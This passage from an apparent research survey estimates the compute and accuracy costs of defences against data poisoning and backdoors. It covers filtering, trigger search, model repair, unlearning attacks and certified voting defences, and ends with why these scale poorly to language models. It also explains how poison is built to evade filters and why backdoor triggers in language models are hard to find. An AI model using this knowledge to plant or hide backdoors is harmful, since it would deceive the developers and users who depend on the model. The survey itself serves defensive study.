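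Some methods need a gradient for every document. Computing these gradients with a 1-billion-parameter model would take three times as much arithmetic as the plain filter, or 1.4% of the main training run. But each gradient would take up two gigabytes even when stored as 16-bit numbers, so the defender would have to compress it or use it immediately. Computing the gradients with the 70-billion-parameter model would take as much arithmetic as training it again.

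Testing every word, as SCOUT does, would be even slower. A 1,000-token document needs about 1,000 passes, each over nearly the whole document. With a 1-billion-parameter probe, that would take almost five times as much computation as training the 70-billion-parameter model. A method that adds less than a third to a fine-tuning run on short texts can therefore be impractical for pretraining.

Large developers easily have enough compute to run a simple filter, but the filter must also detect the poison. One trained to reject low-quality text would probably let through much of the plainly written poison used in the agent-backdoor experiments.

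### Poison designed to pass the filters

An attacker who knows which filters a developer uses can design poison to get past them. Koh and colleagues showed this in 2018 for linear classifiers and all five filters they tested. The filters stopped every existing attack the team tried, none of which was designed with the filters in mind. The team's own attacks, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam-detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

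To evade a filter, the attacker has to find poison that raises the trained model's loss and that the filter would accept. This adds constraints to a bilevel problem that was already slow to solve. The filter's calculations also change with the poison, because poisoned examples shift the class averages and become one another's neighbours.

Tightly grouped poisoned examples can get past a nearest-neighbour filter because each one has close neighbours. Forming the group from repeated copies also reduces the attacker's work, since fewer distinct examples need optimising. Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, under a fixed filter whose accepted region is convex (no holes or dents), two distinct poisoned examples, repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a larger variety could. At 50 training runs per distinct example, optimising two takes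 only 100 runs. A check for duplicates would catch exact copies, so the attacker might have to vary them slightly.

Koh and colleagues' most direct attack was too slow for large datasets. In a faster version, the attacker first chooses a bad model that fits the training data well, then looks for acceptable poison that would lead training to that model. This avoids retraining after every change to the poison, and the gradient-cancelling attack of 2023 uses a similar idea on neural networks. All of these results assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues chose this assumption as a worst case for the defender, but an outsider posting on the web knows far less.

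The web-comment study is more encouraging for defenders, since revising the comments in response to the filters' results didn't significantly improve their chance of passing. Web-text filters reject whole pages for many reasons a commenter can't control, such as the quality of the surrounding article.

Esfandiari and colleagues argue that no attacker can evade detection completely, because poison that changes a model must also leave a statistical difference in the data. Their proof guarantees only detection that is better than guessing. This is consistent with the results of Koh and colleagues, in which an outlier filter caught 248 poisoned images when guessing would have caught 200.

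### Energy use

Researchers who report a defence's overhead usually report time. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the energy used by defences "is not typically measured". They measured it on desktop computers with Intel i9-13900K processors and no separate graphics card, for a defence that trains separate models on parts of CIFAR-10 and combines their predictions by vote.

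Training 500 models used over 200 watt-hours more than training 15, an increase of more than 10%. This implies that the 15-model run used roughly 2 kilowatt-hours or less, which costs well under a dollar at typical household prices. The increase is small for 33 times as many models because each one trains on a much smaller part of the data. Accuracy changed more, falling from above 80% with 15 models to about 50% with 500. Changing the share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use because the defence processes clean and poisoned images in the same way.

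Losada and colleagues compared two settings of one defence, so their measurements don't show how much energy it adds to ordinary training. They also warn that an attacker who could monitor a network's power consumption might recognise which defence it was running and switch to an attack that the defence handles badly.

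## How long does it take to check or repair a trained model?

Published times for checking or repairing a small image classifier range from seven seconds to nearly five hours, on graphics cards from 2017 and 2018. Some of the quick methods usually leave the backdoor in place, and a repair can lower a model's accuracy even if the model had no backdoor.

A company that downloads a model rarely gets the training data, so it can't filter that data and has to check or repair the finished model, usually with a few thousand clean examples of its own. The attacker may have needed little computing time, since the July 2026 demonstration on an open-weight model took only about an hour of fine-tuning.

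### Searching for a trigger in each class

Neural Cleanse (2019) uses a side effect of backdoors. Making a model classify photographs of frogs, trucks and cats as ships normally requires changing a large part of each image, but if "ship" is the attacker's target class, the same small patch works on all of them.

The defender therefore takes each class t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that gives other images that label. A mask m sets which pixels to cover and a pattern p sets what to put there. Over the clean images x, the defender minimises

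average of L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ × (size of m).

The first part falls as the model labels more images t, and the second keeps the patch small. After finding a patch for every class, the defender flags a class as suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median by more than twice the typical deviation. To repair the model, the defender adds the reconstructed patch to clean images and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels, which teaches it to ignore the patch.

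Each class needs its own search, so the time is proportional to the number of classes. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured 385 seconds on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 1,865 seconds on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes, or 38 and 43 seconds per class. At 40 seconds per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 11 hours, even if its images were as small as CIFAR-10's. If a trigger works only on images from one class, the defender could have to search every ordered pair of classes. GTSRB has 1,806 such pairs, which would take about 22 hours at 43 seconds each.

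TABOR keeps the loop over classes and adds restrictions on what the patch may look like, which slows each search. DeepInspect avoids the loop by training one generator to produce candidate triggers for all classes. Its time rose by only a fifth between the two datasets, from 394 to 472 seconds.

The comparison of patch sizes also assumes that the attacker targeted few classes. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers aimed at seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, Neural Cleanse found none of them, because most classes had small patches.

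### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-pruning removes neurons without first searching for the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, records how strongly each neuron responds, and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images falls to a set limit. Neurons that barely respond to clean images may be the ones that respond to the trigger. Fine-tuning on clean images then restores most of the lost accuracy. The amount of work doesn't depend on the number of classes, but Zeng and colleagues needed more than 100 rounds of pruning.

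Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images, then trains the other to give correct labels while matching the first copy's internal responses. Each stage lasts 20 epochs, and the second runs both copies, so the whole process takes about as much computation as 60 ordinary epochs on the clean images.

### Unlearning the worst trigger

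I-BAU, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, searches for a trigger without asking which class it belongs to. It solves

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C.

Here δ is a single change added to all n clean images, yᵢ is each image's correct label and C limits the size of the change. The inner search finds the change that most disrupts the model's answers, and the outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model answers correctly despite it. The method uses one change for all the images because a backdoor trigger has to work on all of them. Adversarial training has a similar formula but finds a separate change for each image.

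Alternating between the two steps gave erratic results in 20 test runs, because the worst δ changes whenever the parameters do and plain alternation ignores this. I-BAU adds the missing term to the gradient, using the same implicit differentiation as the bilevel attacks. Here, the matrix to invert contains second derivatives with respect to δ, which has only 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image. The matrix therefore has 9.4 million entries, compared with 121 trillion in the Hessian of a network with 11 million parameters. I-BAU doesn't build even this smaller matrix, because about five rounds of an iterative solver give a good enough approximation.

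One round of I-BAU therefore takes roughly as much work as five epochs on the clean images, and one round was usually enough against a single trigger. The measured times on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this count, since I-BAU took 6.8 seconds and NAD took 80, which is 1.3 to 1.4 seconds per epoch for both.

### The published times

The first two columns of times below come from Zeng and colleagues (2021), who used a small VGG network, TITAN Xp cards and 5,000 clean images, and timed each method until the attack success rate fell below 20%. The success column shows how many of seven single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10 each method reduced to a success rate below 20% in the same tests. The last column comes from the 2022 revision of *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a test platform for backdoor attacks and defences and gives times on a Quadro RTX 6000. All times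 are in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2021 | GTSRB, 2021 | Backdoors removed, CIFAR-10, 2021 | Quadro RTX 6000, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 385 | 1,865 | 5 of 7 | 1,800 |
| TABOR | 1,123 | 3,530 | 4 of 7 | 4,200 |
| DeepInspect | 394 | 472 | 3 of 7 | 410 |
| Fine-pruning | 45 | 84 | 1 of 7 | 2,100 |
| NAD | 80 | 79 | 6 of 7 | not tested |
| I-BAU | 7 | 8 | 7 of 7 | not tested |
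| Adversarial retraining | not tested | not tested | not tested | 17,000 |

The offline methods that Pang and colleagues measured took from 46 to 17,000 seconds, though their summary gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000. The fastest was NeuronInspect, which looks for unusual patterns in explanations of a model's answers, and the slowest was adversarial retraining. In Zeng and colleagues' measurements, I-BAU was about 7 times as fast as the most efficient alternative on CIFAR-10 and about 10 times as fast on GTSRB, though they say it is more than 13 times as fast.

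Fine-pruning took 45 seconds in one study and 35 minutes in the other, on a newer graphics card. It was much faster than Neural Cleanse in the first study and slightly slower in the second. The times probably differ because of the network, the number of rounds and the stopping rule, which may also have affected how well the defence worked. After the 45-second run, the basic BadNets backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The 35-minute run cut the success rate of a similar backdoor from 93% to about 10% and hardly changed accuracy. A defender who allows only the shorter time could therefore be left with a poisoned model.

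The GTSRB times are harder to believe. In the 2021 results, fine-pruning never got the success rate of a single-target backdoor on GTSRB below 40%, so it's unclear what its 84 seconds measure. NAD got them all below 20%, but it also cut accuracy from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. Its standard recipe flips images at random, which ruins traffic signs, though it does no harm to pictures of frogs. Even on CIFAR-10, four of NAD's six successes lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. I-BAU's eight seconds cover one round, but the published GTSRB success rates come from models that had been through 100 rounds, which would take about 13 minutes at the same speed.

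None of the times include collecting the 5,000 clean images, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. With only 100 clean images, Neural Cleanse left one backdoor working 99.9% of the time. I-BAU cut that backdoor's success rate to 4%, but the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 77%. The defender also has to choose learning rates and decide when to stop without knowing the trigger, whereas the researchers could check the attack success rate after every round.

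### Screening inputs while the model runs

STRIP checks each input as it arrives, without changing the model. It blends the input with clean images and runs the model on each blend. A photograph of a frog blended with a truck and then with a ship should produce varied or uncertain predictions. If the input contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. STRIP measures this with entropy, −Σ p log p over the class probabilities p, and rejects inputs whose blends have unusually low entropy.

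Pang and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per input and describe the overhead of such online methods as negligible. That is fair for one photograph, but checking a million would take 50 hours on the same card. In their tests, they set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly rejected 5% of clean inputs, or 50,000 per million.

At that threshold, STRIP caught 99% of triggered inputs for IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the poisoned model together, but only 7% for BadNets, where rejecting inputs at random would have caught 5%. Neural Cleanse flagged BadNets but missed IMC. A defender who wants to catch both attacks has to spend compute on both methods, running Neural Cleanse when the model arrives and STRIP for as long as the model is in use.

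### What a repair does to a clean model

Benchmarks usually report a repair's cost as the accuracy a poisoned model loses. Some of that loss would have happened to any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, separate out this part by training a twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. (The benchmark software doesn't accept zero poison, so most twins contained up to ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor.) They run the same defence on both models and call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container. Then

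reported cost = tare + extra loss on the poisoned model.

The table shows their averages for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18, in percentage points of accuracy over up to eleven training runs. A negative number means that accuracy rose, or that it fell less on the poisoned model than on the twin.

| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Extra loss on the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
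| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Xu and colleagues warn against reading the last column as the effect on accuracy of removing the backdoor, because the poisoned models started about two points less accurate than their twins. If fine-tuning brought every model to 93%, a model that started at 94% would lose a point and one that started at 91% would gain two, and neither change would have anything to do with a backdoor. Comparing each poisoned model with its twin accounts for what the defence does to a clean model, but it doesn't separate how much of the remaining difference comes from removal and how much from the lower start.

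Low starting accuracy had already misled some researchers. BackdoorBench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined, trains its models for 100 epochs. For three of its sixteen attacks, the first reduction in training step size was set for epoch 100, so it never happened and the models stayed undertrained. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD then seemed to improve them. On twins for WaNet, one of the three attacks, these defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the team corrected the training schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. The team read 48 defence papers in full and found two that relied on the affected results to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy.

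The tare matters most to somebody checking a downloaded model that is probably clean. If the model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost.

With p at 1%, I-BAU would lose 5.7 points on average and fine-tuning 0.14. So although I-BAU was the fastest repair in the 2021 timings, running it on every download as a precaution might not be worthwhile. Its loss seems to vary widely with the set-up, though. On poisoned CIFAR-10 models, Zeng and colleagues reported losses of 1 to 3 points against the seven single-target backdoors, 6 points when one trigger shifted every class to the next, and 8.5 points when they planted seven triggers at once.

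Checking first and repairing only suspicious models helps less than one would hope. Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of 50 twins across seven attacks, although none of the 50 had a working backdoor. Unnecessary repair of the five BadNets twins it flagged caused an average loss of 2.7 points.

The same study also measured two things that the timings leave out. A clean model lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. ANP, another pruning method, had a tare of 2.49 points on the BadNets twins when its threshold was chosen using the attack success rate. A real defender can't choose the threshold that way, and the tare rose to 6.44 points with a rule that didn't use the attack success rate.

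The measurements for seven attacks and eight defences took 118 GPU-hours. A defender who has only downloaded a model can't train an exact twin, but can train a clean model with the same recipe. Using this substitute gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and one other defence. For less stable methods, including Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, the average error was at least 1.58 points, so the defender would have to train and repair several models.

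### Language models

To search a language model for a trigger, a defender must first guess the attacker's intended output, because there is no short list of classes to try. That output could be a command, a flaw in a program or a slightly biased answer. There are also too many possible triggers to test. The *Winter Soldier* experiments used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, which allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ sequences of three tokens. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 3,700 years. Gradients can guide the search, but only towards an output that the defender has already specified. The agent backdoor that survived post-training best had ordinary text as its trigger, so looking only for strange strings would miss it.

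STRIP would be slow to screen prompts for a large language model. A text version could replace some of the words in a prompt and check whether the answer stays suspiciously fixed. Reading a 1,000-token prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so screening one prompt with 100 altered copies would take 35 seconds on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A 4-billion-parameter model would need two seconds. Both times are calculated and exclude the time needed to write any answers.

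I-BAU's formula is easier to adapt, in theory, because the defender can add δ to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model instead of choosing actual words. But the method also needs a correct answer for each example. Unlike an image with a single label, a request for a program has many acceptable answers, and a subtly insecure program can look much like an acceptable one.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still be tried on any open-weight model, but it may fail without examples of the trigger, as clean post-training did against the agent backdoor. Further training can also damage a healthy language model. *Backdoor unlearning generalization*, a 2026 study cited by Xu and colleagues, attributes its models' loss of capability to "the cost of continual pretraining itself".

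### Poison that slows down unlearning

A developer who still has the training data and knows which examples to remove can retrain without them. Machine unlearning is meant to produce nearly the same result faster. Companies want it mainly for privacy, because people can demand the deletion of their data, but it could also remove known poison. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed in *Hard to Forget* that an attacker can poison the data to make unlearning slow.

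They attacked a certified unlearning method for linear models. When a user asks for an example to be deleted, the method changes the parameters by Δθ = H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss and H is the Hessian. This is only an approximation. In the earlier estimate of a mean from 0, 1, 2 and 3, deleting the 3 this way moves the estimate from 1.5 to 1.125, while retraining gives exactly 1. Random noise added during the original training hides small errors of this kind. The method keeps a running upper bound on the error, which grows after each deletion by

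γ × ‖X‖ × ‖Δθ‖ × ‖XΔθ‖,

where X is the remaining data and γ depends on the loss function. Once the bound passes a limit, the method has to retrain from scratch, which takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick update.

The attacker contributes slightly altered examples that make Δθ unusually large when they are deleted, then asks for their deletion one at a time. Finding the best alterations is again a bilevel problem. Marchant and colleagues found that ignoring the poison's effect on the trained model barely reduced the attack's effectiveness and cut the computation from 29 seconds to 9 on a P100 processor. Across all the versions they tried, the computation took between 3.5 and 39 seconds.

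They measured the damage by counting how many requests the method handled before its first full retraining. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for logistic regression, with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. The last column gives the estimated extra computing time per request, assuming a retraining takes 1,000 times as long as an update and later retrainings happen at the same rate.

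| Dataset | Requests before retraining, normal | Requests before retraining, poisoned | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8 | 13 times |
| MNIST, all digits | 72 | 19 | 3.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 39 | 2.8 times |
| Phone-sensor recordings of activities | 42 | 9 | 4.2 times |

The model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer watching accuracy would notice nothing. The attacker also didn't need the real training data, because poison made from similar images worked about as well.

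The practical damage is small for now, because logistic regression on these datasets takes little time to retrain. Each poisoned example also works only once, so the attacker eventually runs out of them. A company could limit the harm further by collecting deletion requests and retraining at most once a day to process them. Stronger regularisation also helps. On the two-digit dataset, it raised the number of requests handled under attack from 8 to 512, but accuracy fell from 95% to 93%.

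The attack would be far more serious for a model that takes weeks to train, but in 2022 nobody had a certified unlearning method for deep networks. The approximate methods available then ran a fixed number of steps, so poison couldn't slow them down, but Marchant and colleagues warn that poison might stop these methods from deleting the data properly.

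## What does a provable guarantee cost?

A provable guarantee against poisoning can require little more training than an ordinary model, but the best-known method has to run dozens or thousands of models for every prediction and is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 version of this method classified about 70% of clean images correctly. It could guarantee a correct answer on half of the test images only if the attacker had added or removed at most nine training images.

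The defences in the last two sections have only been shown to stop the attacks they were tested against. Koh and colleagues' filters stopped every existing attack, then failed against new ones designed to evade them. A certified defence provides a proof instead. For a particular input, it gives a number r and guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same whichever r training examples the attacker adds or removes. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and has unlimited computing power, so faster optimisation doesn't help the attacker, and only the number of examples they can add or remove matters.

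A certificate guarantees that poison can't change the model's answer, but not that the answer is correct. Altering an image counts as two changes because it is equivalent to removing one image and adding another. An input without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the proof may be too weak to cover it. The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

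### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which they believe gave the first certificate of this kind against arbitrary added or removed examples.

1. Compute a number from each training example alone, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, and use its remainder after division by k to put the example into one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in sorted order, so that the model depends on nothing except the contents of its part.
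3. Run all k models on each new input and return the answer with the most votes.

The first step must assign examples so that adding one doesn't move any of the others to a different part. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in turn, one extra image at the start of the dataset would change every part. With DPA, the extra image changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 61 for "frog", 30 for "truck" and 9 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a vote for "frog" into a vote for "truck" and narrows the gap by two. After 15 poisoned examples the vote is 46 to 45, and the answer is still "frog". A sixteenth could reverse it. In general the certificate is

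r = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate above k/2.

### What DPA costs

Each example goes to exactly one model, so training all k models for one epoch processes as many examples as one epoch of ordinary training. The running time still grows with k because starting and finishing each training run takes a fixed amount of time. The table's last column is calculated from the time per model that Levine and Feizi report for a single GPU. The certificate column shows how many added or removed examples the method can tolerate while guaranteeing a correct answer on half of the test images.

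| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

Developers can train the models in parallel, so training time is a small problem compared with the loss of accuracy. Each of the 1,200 MNIST models gets 50 examples, which is enough for a network to learn to read most digits, but 1,000 CIFAR-10 images aren't enough to tell frogs from trucks reliably. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in earlier sections were right 92–95% of the time, though most used a newer type of network. For nearly any developer, protection against nine images isn't worth losing over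 20 points of accuracy.

The certificate also covers far fewer changes than the attacks in the literature make. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 usually alter 500 images, which count as 1,000 changes, more than 100 times what DPA could guarantee for half the test set. Using 250 models instead of 50 raised the share of test images with a certificate for 20 changes from 19% to 34%, but the 250-model classifier is wrong on almost half of all clean images.

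The trade-off between computation and protection improves when the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's second method trains the layers that compute features once, on all the images without their labels. Each of the k models then only has to learn which features go with which label. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, the method reached 89.0% accuracy, and for half of the test images its guarantee held against up to 392 wrong labels. It works only if the images are trustworthy, as they might be when a company photographs its own products and pays outsiders to label them. Even then, the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues flipped 1,000 labels, about two and a half times as many as the guarantee covered.

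### Paying for a better certificate

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this worst case less severe by using each example to train several models. Finite Aggregation splits the data into k × d smaller parts and trains k × d models, using each part for d of them. Every model still trains on 1/k of the data, so accuracy hardly changes.

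A poisoned example now reaches d models, but some of those already vote for the runner-up and have nothing more to give. If a share a of the d models votes for the winner and a share b for the runner-up, one poisoned example can narrow the gap by at most

(1 + a − b) / k

of all votes, instead of 2/k. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the worst case is 1.3/k, about a third less. The attacker can still aim for the groups of models where the damage is greatest, and the proof allows for that.

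Training and prediction each take d times as much computation. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the largest improvement came from d = 32, which requires 1,600 models. The share of test images classified correctly and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. At DPA's speed of about a minute and a half per model, training would take 40 hours instead of 75 minutes. On MNIST, the same d requires 38,400 models and nearly nine days of training, for a gain of at most three percentage points.

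These figures treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose different poison for each one. A real attacker has to choose one set of poison for the whole test set, so the accuracy that DPA guarantees across it is somewhat higher. Wang and colleagues were able to compute this higher figure for a single poisoned example, with k = 50 on CIFAR-10. It was 68.8%, compared with 67.9% when they treated images separately.

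Better voting schemes may not improve the guarantee much further. Each part must be large enough to train a useful model. If that takes m examples, a dataset of N examples makes N/m parts, and the certificate can't exceed half that number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat DPA or Finite Aggregation by more than a constant factor, provided these two use the learning method that needs the least data. The main way to improve the guarantee would then be to learn better from few examples, which fits the large gain that Levine and Feizi got from shared features.

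### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the training data, trains a model on the result, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise flips a large share of the labels, a few more flips by an attacker barely change the mix of datasets the models learn from, so they can't change the most common answer unless another answer was nearly as common.

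For two classes, suppose the noise flips each label with probability q, and a model trained on the noisy labels gives a different answer from the usual one with probability at most p. The prediction then can't change while the number of flipped labels is at most

log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 1% and q = 10%, the bound is 0.9 flips, so the method can't guarantee the answer against one flip. With q = 40%, the bound is 19.9, enough for 19 flips. But few models give the same answer 99% of the time when 40% of the labels are wrong, so a stronger guarantee again lowers accuracy.

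The developer also has to establish p. To be 99.9% sure by brute force that p is below 1%, the developer needs at least 688 models that all give the same answer, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. Each model trains on the entire dataset, so this takes 688 times as much computation as ordinary training, while DPA's 50 or 1,000 models together process the data once per epoch. The developer can reuse the trained models for every input, but each new input adds another small chance that a certificate is wrong.

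*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) avoids the retraining by using linear classifiers, for which it can calculate a bound on p directly. It reports minimal extra running time and certificates with no chance of error. However, the restriction to linear models hurts performance. According to Levine and Feizi, accuracy on MNIST was below 60%, and most test images had no certificate for even 200 flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier worked on features from a separate network, half of the test images had a certificate for 175 flipped labels.

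Smoothing can also cover changes to the images. Levine and Feizi describe one such method whose largest certificate, for a set of 13,007 digits, allowed a total change of two pixels across the training set. Bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data, does better. It certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten changes, with a 0.1% chance of error, while DPA certified more than 46% with no chance of error. Wang and colleagues, who made this comparison, note that bagging covers a slightly wider range of attacks.

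### Bounding every possible model

All these methods change how the developer trains the model, and most need many copies of it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model and stores a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, which together cover every model that poisoned data could have produced. The limits start equal, and each training step moves them apart far enough to allow for the worst possible poison.

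If an attacker can replace one example in a batch of 100, the replacement could have a gradient of any size, so the method has to cap every gradient, for example at 1 in either direction. If the other 99 examples each have a gradient of 0.2 for a given parameter, the average gradient is between (99 × 0.2 − 1)/100 = 0.188 and (99 × 0.2 + 1)/100 = 0.208. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter ends up in a range 0.002 wide. At the next step, the method has to compute the clean examples' gradients over that whole range, so those gradients become ranges too, and the parameter's range widens faster. After training, the developer runs an input through the model using these ranges instead of exact parameters. If the same class has the highest score throughout the ranges, no allowed poison can change the model's answer for that input.

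Arithmetic on ranges takes up to four times as much work as arithmetic on single numbers, but Sosnin and colleagues found that the overhead compared with ordinary training was typically less than twofold. The developer also needs only one model to make predictions. Judged by running time alone, this is the best certificate so far.

The method's ranges grow too wide to prove anything because it treats each parameter separately, as if the attacker could choose different poison for each one, and allows new poison in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs, and that guarantees were weaker for problems with many classes. The certificate also holds only for one order of the data, one set of starting values and fixed training settings. A developer can keep all of these fixed, but can't easily avoid long training.

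Writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem can, in principle, give exact limits. That problem is NP-hard in general, and its size alone rules it out for most networks. A network with ten million parameters trained for 10,000 steps would give about 100 billion unknowns, before counting the training data.

### Exact certificates for wrong labels

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case in which the exact answer is easy to compute. As a network's layers become wider, the trained network behaves more like a simpler model that compares each new input with every training example, and at infinite width the two are equivalent. If regularisation is also strong enough, each training example raises or lowers a class's score by a fixed amount, and flipping the example's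 label reverses the sign of that amount.

The attacker's best plan is then to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. If four examples contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 in favour of the current answer, the total is 10. Flipping the label of the largest contributor reduces the total to 2, and flipping the next reduces it to −4. The second flip changes the answer, so the exact certificate is one flip. For a whole dataset, the developer sorts the contributions and counts how many flips it takes to change the answer. An earlier exact method had to solve an NP-hard problem and could handle only a few hundred training examples.

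The largest training sets in the study were MNIST, with 60,000 images, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. For CIFAR-10, the network was infinitely wide but had only one hidden layer and worked on features from another network. Some test images still had a correct, certified answer after 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's method with 1,000 models can't certify an answer against more than 500 flipped labels for any image.

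Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined their method with voting. On ordinary processors, computing one CIFAR-10 certificate with this version took from 5 seconds with 50 models to just under two minutes with 500, and one MNIST certificate took from 8 seconds to about four minutes. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take between 14 hours and two weeks. The developer could compute certificates only for decisions that matter.

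Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether so many models are necessary. DPA's proof assumes that one wrong label can change any model's vote, which is too pessimistic for a strongly regularised model trained on thousands of examples. By counting how many label flips each model can withstand, they could guarantee half of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 against 219 flips with 10 models, but only 173 with 1,000. This comparison is within one strongly regularised set-up, and Levine and Feizi had already reached 392 flips with 1,000 models of a different kind.

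These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from the infinite one's by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of its width, so the two could still give different predictions when the decision is close. For ordinary networks, the team had to use an earlier version of Sosnin and colleagues' method, which took so much computation that they tested it only on CIFAR-10 with a few parts.

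### Could a certificate cover 250 documents?

Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues all certified image classifiers trained on at most 60,000 images. A large language model trains on billions of documents, and about 250 poisoned ones were enough to implant a simple backdoor. A voting defence's guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so those 250 documents should be compared with the nine CIFAR-10 images that DPA could tolerate, even though they are a far smaller share of their training set.

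The k/2 limit means that a guarantee against 250 documents needs at least 500 models, even if they always agree. At the ratios that Levine and Feizi achieved, covering half of all inputs would take roughly 700 to 1,500 models. Suppose a developer splits the 260 billion training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study into 500 parts. Each part has 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 26 million parameters. Running all 500 models would take about as much computation as running the original, and training them would take only 1/500 as much as training the original, but each would be a very weak language model.

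If the models are to stay useful, the guarantee takes an impractical amount of compute. Hu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 1,728 GPU-hours. Training 500 such models on separate text would take 50 trillion tokens and 864,000 GPU-hours, and all 500 would have to run to generate each word of an answer. A guarantee against the 500,000 documents in the agent backdoor would take at least a million models.

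Generated text is also harder to certify than a label. The models would have to vote on each token, and the certificate for a whole answer is only as large as its smallest token certificate. One close vote, even between two synonyms, would leave the whole answer with no guarantee.

The other methods don't fit pretraining any better. Exact label certificates assume that only the labels are poisoned, but in pretraining each token is both a label to predict and part of the input for the next prediction. Sosnin and colleagues' ranges would have to stay narrow throughout pretraining, which is far longer than the training runs where they work well. Differential privacy limits how much a few examples can affect the model, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows.

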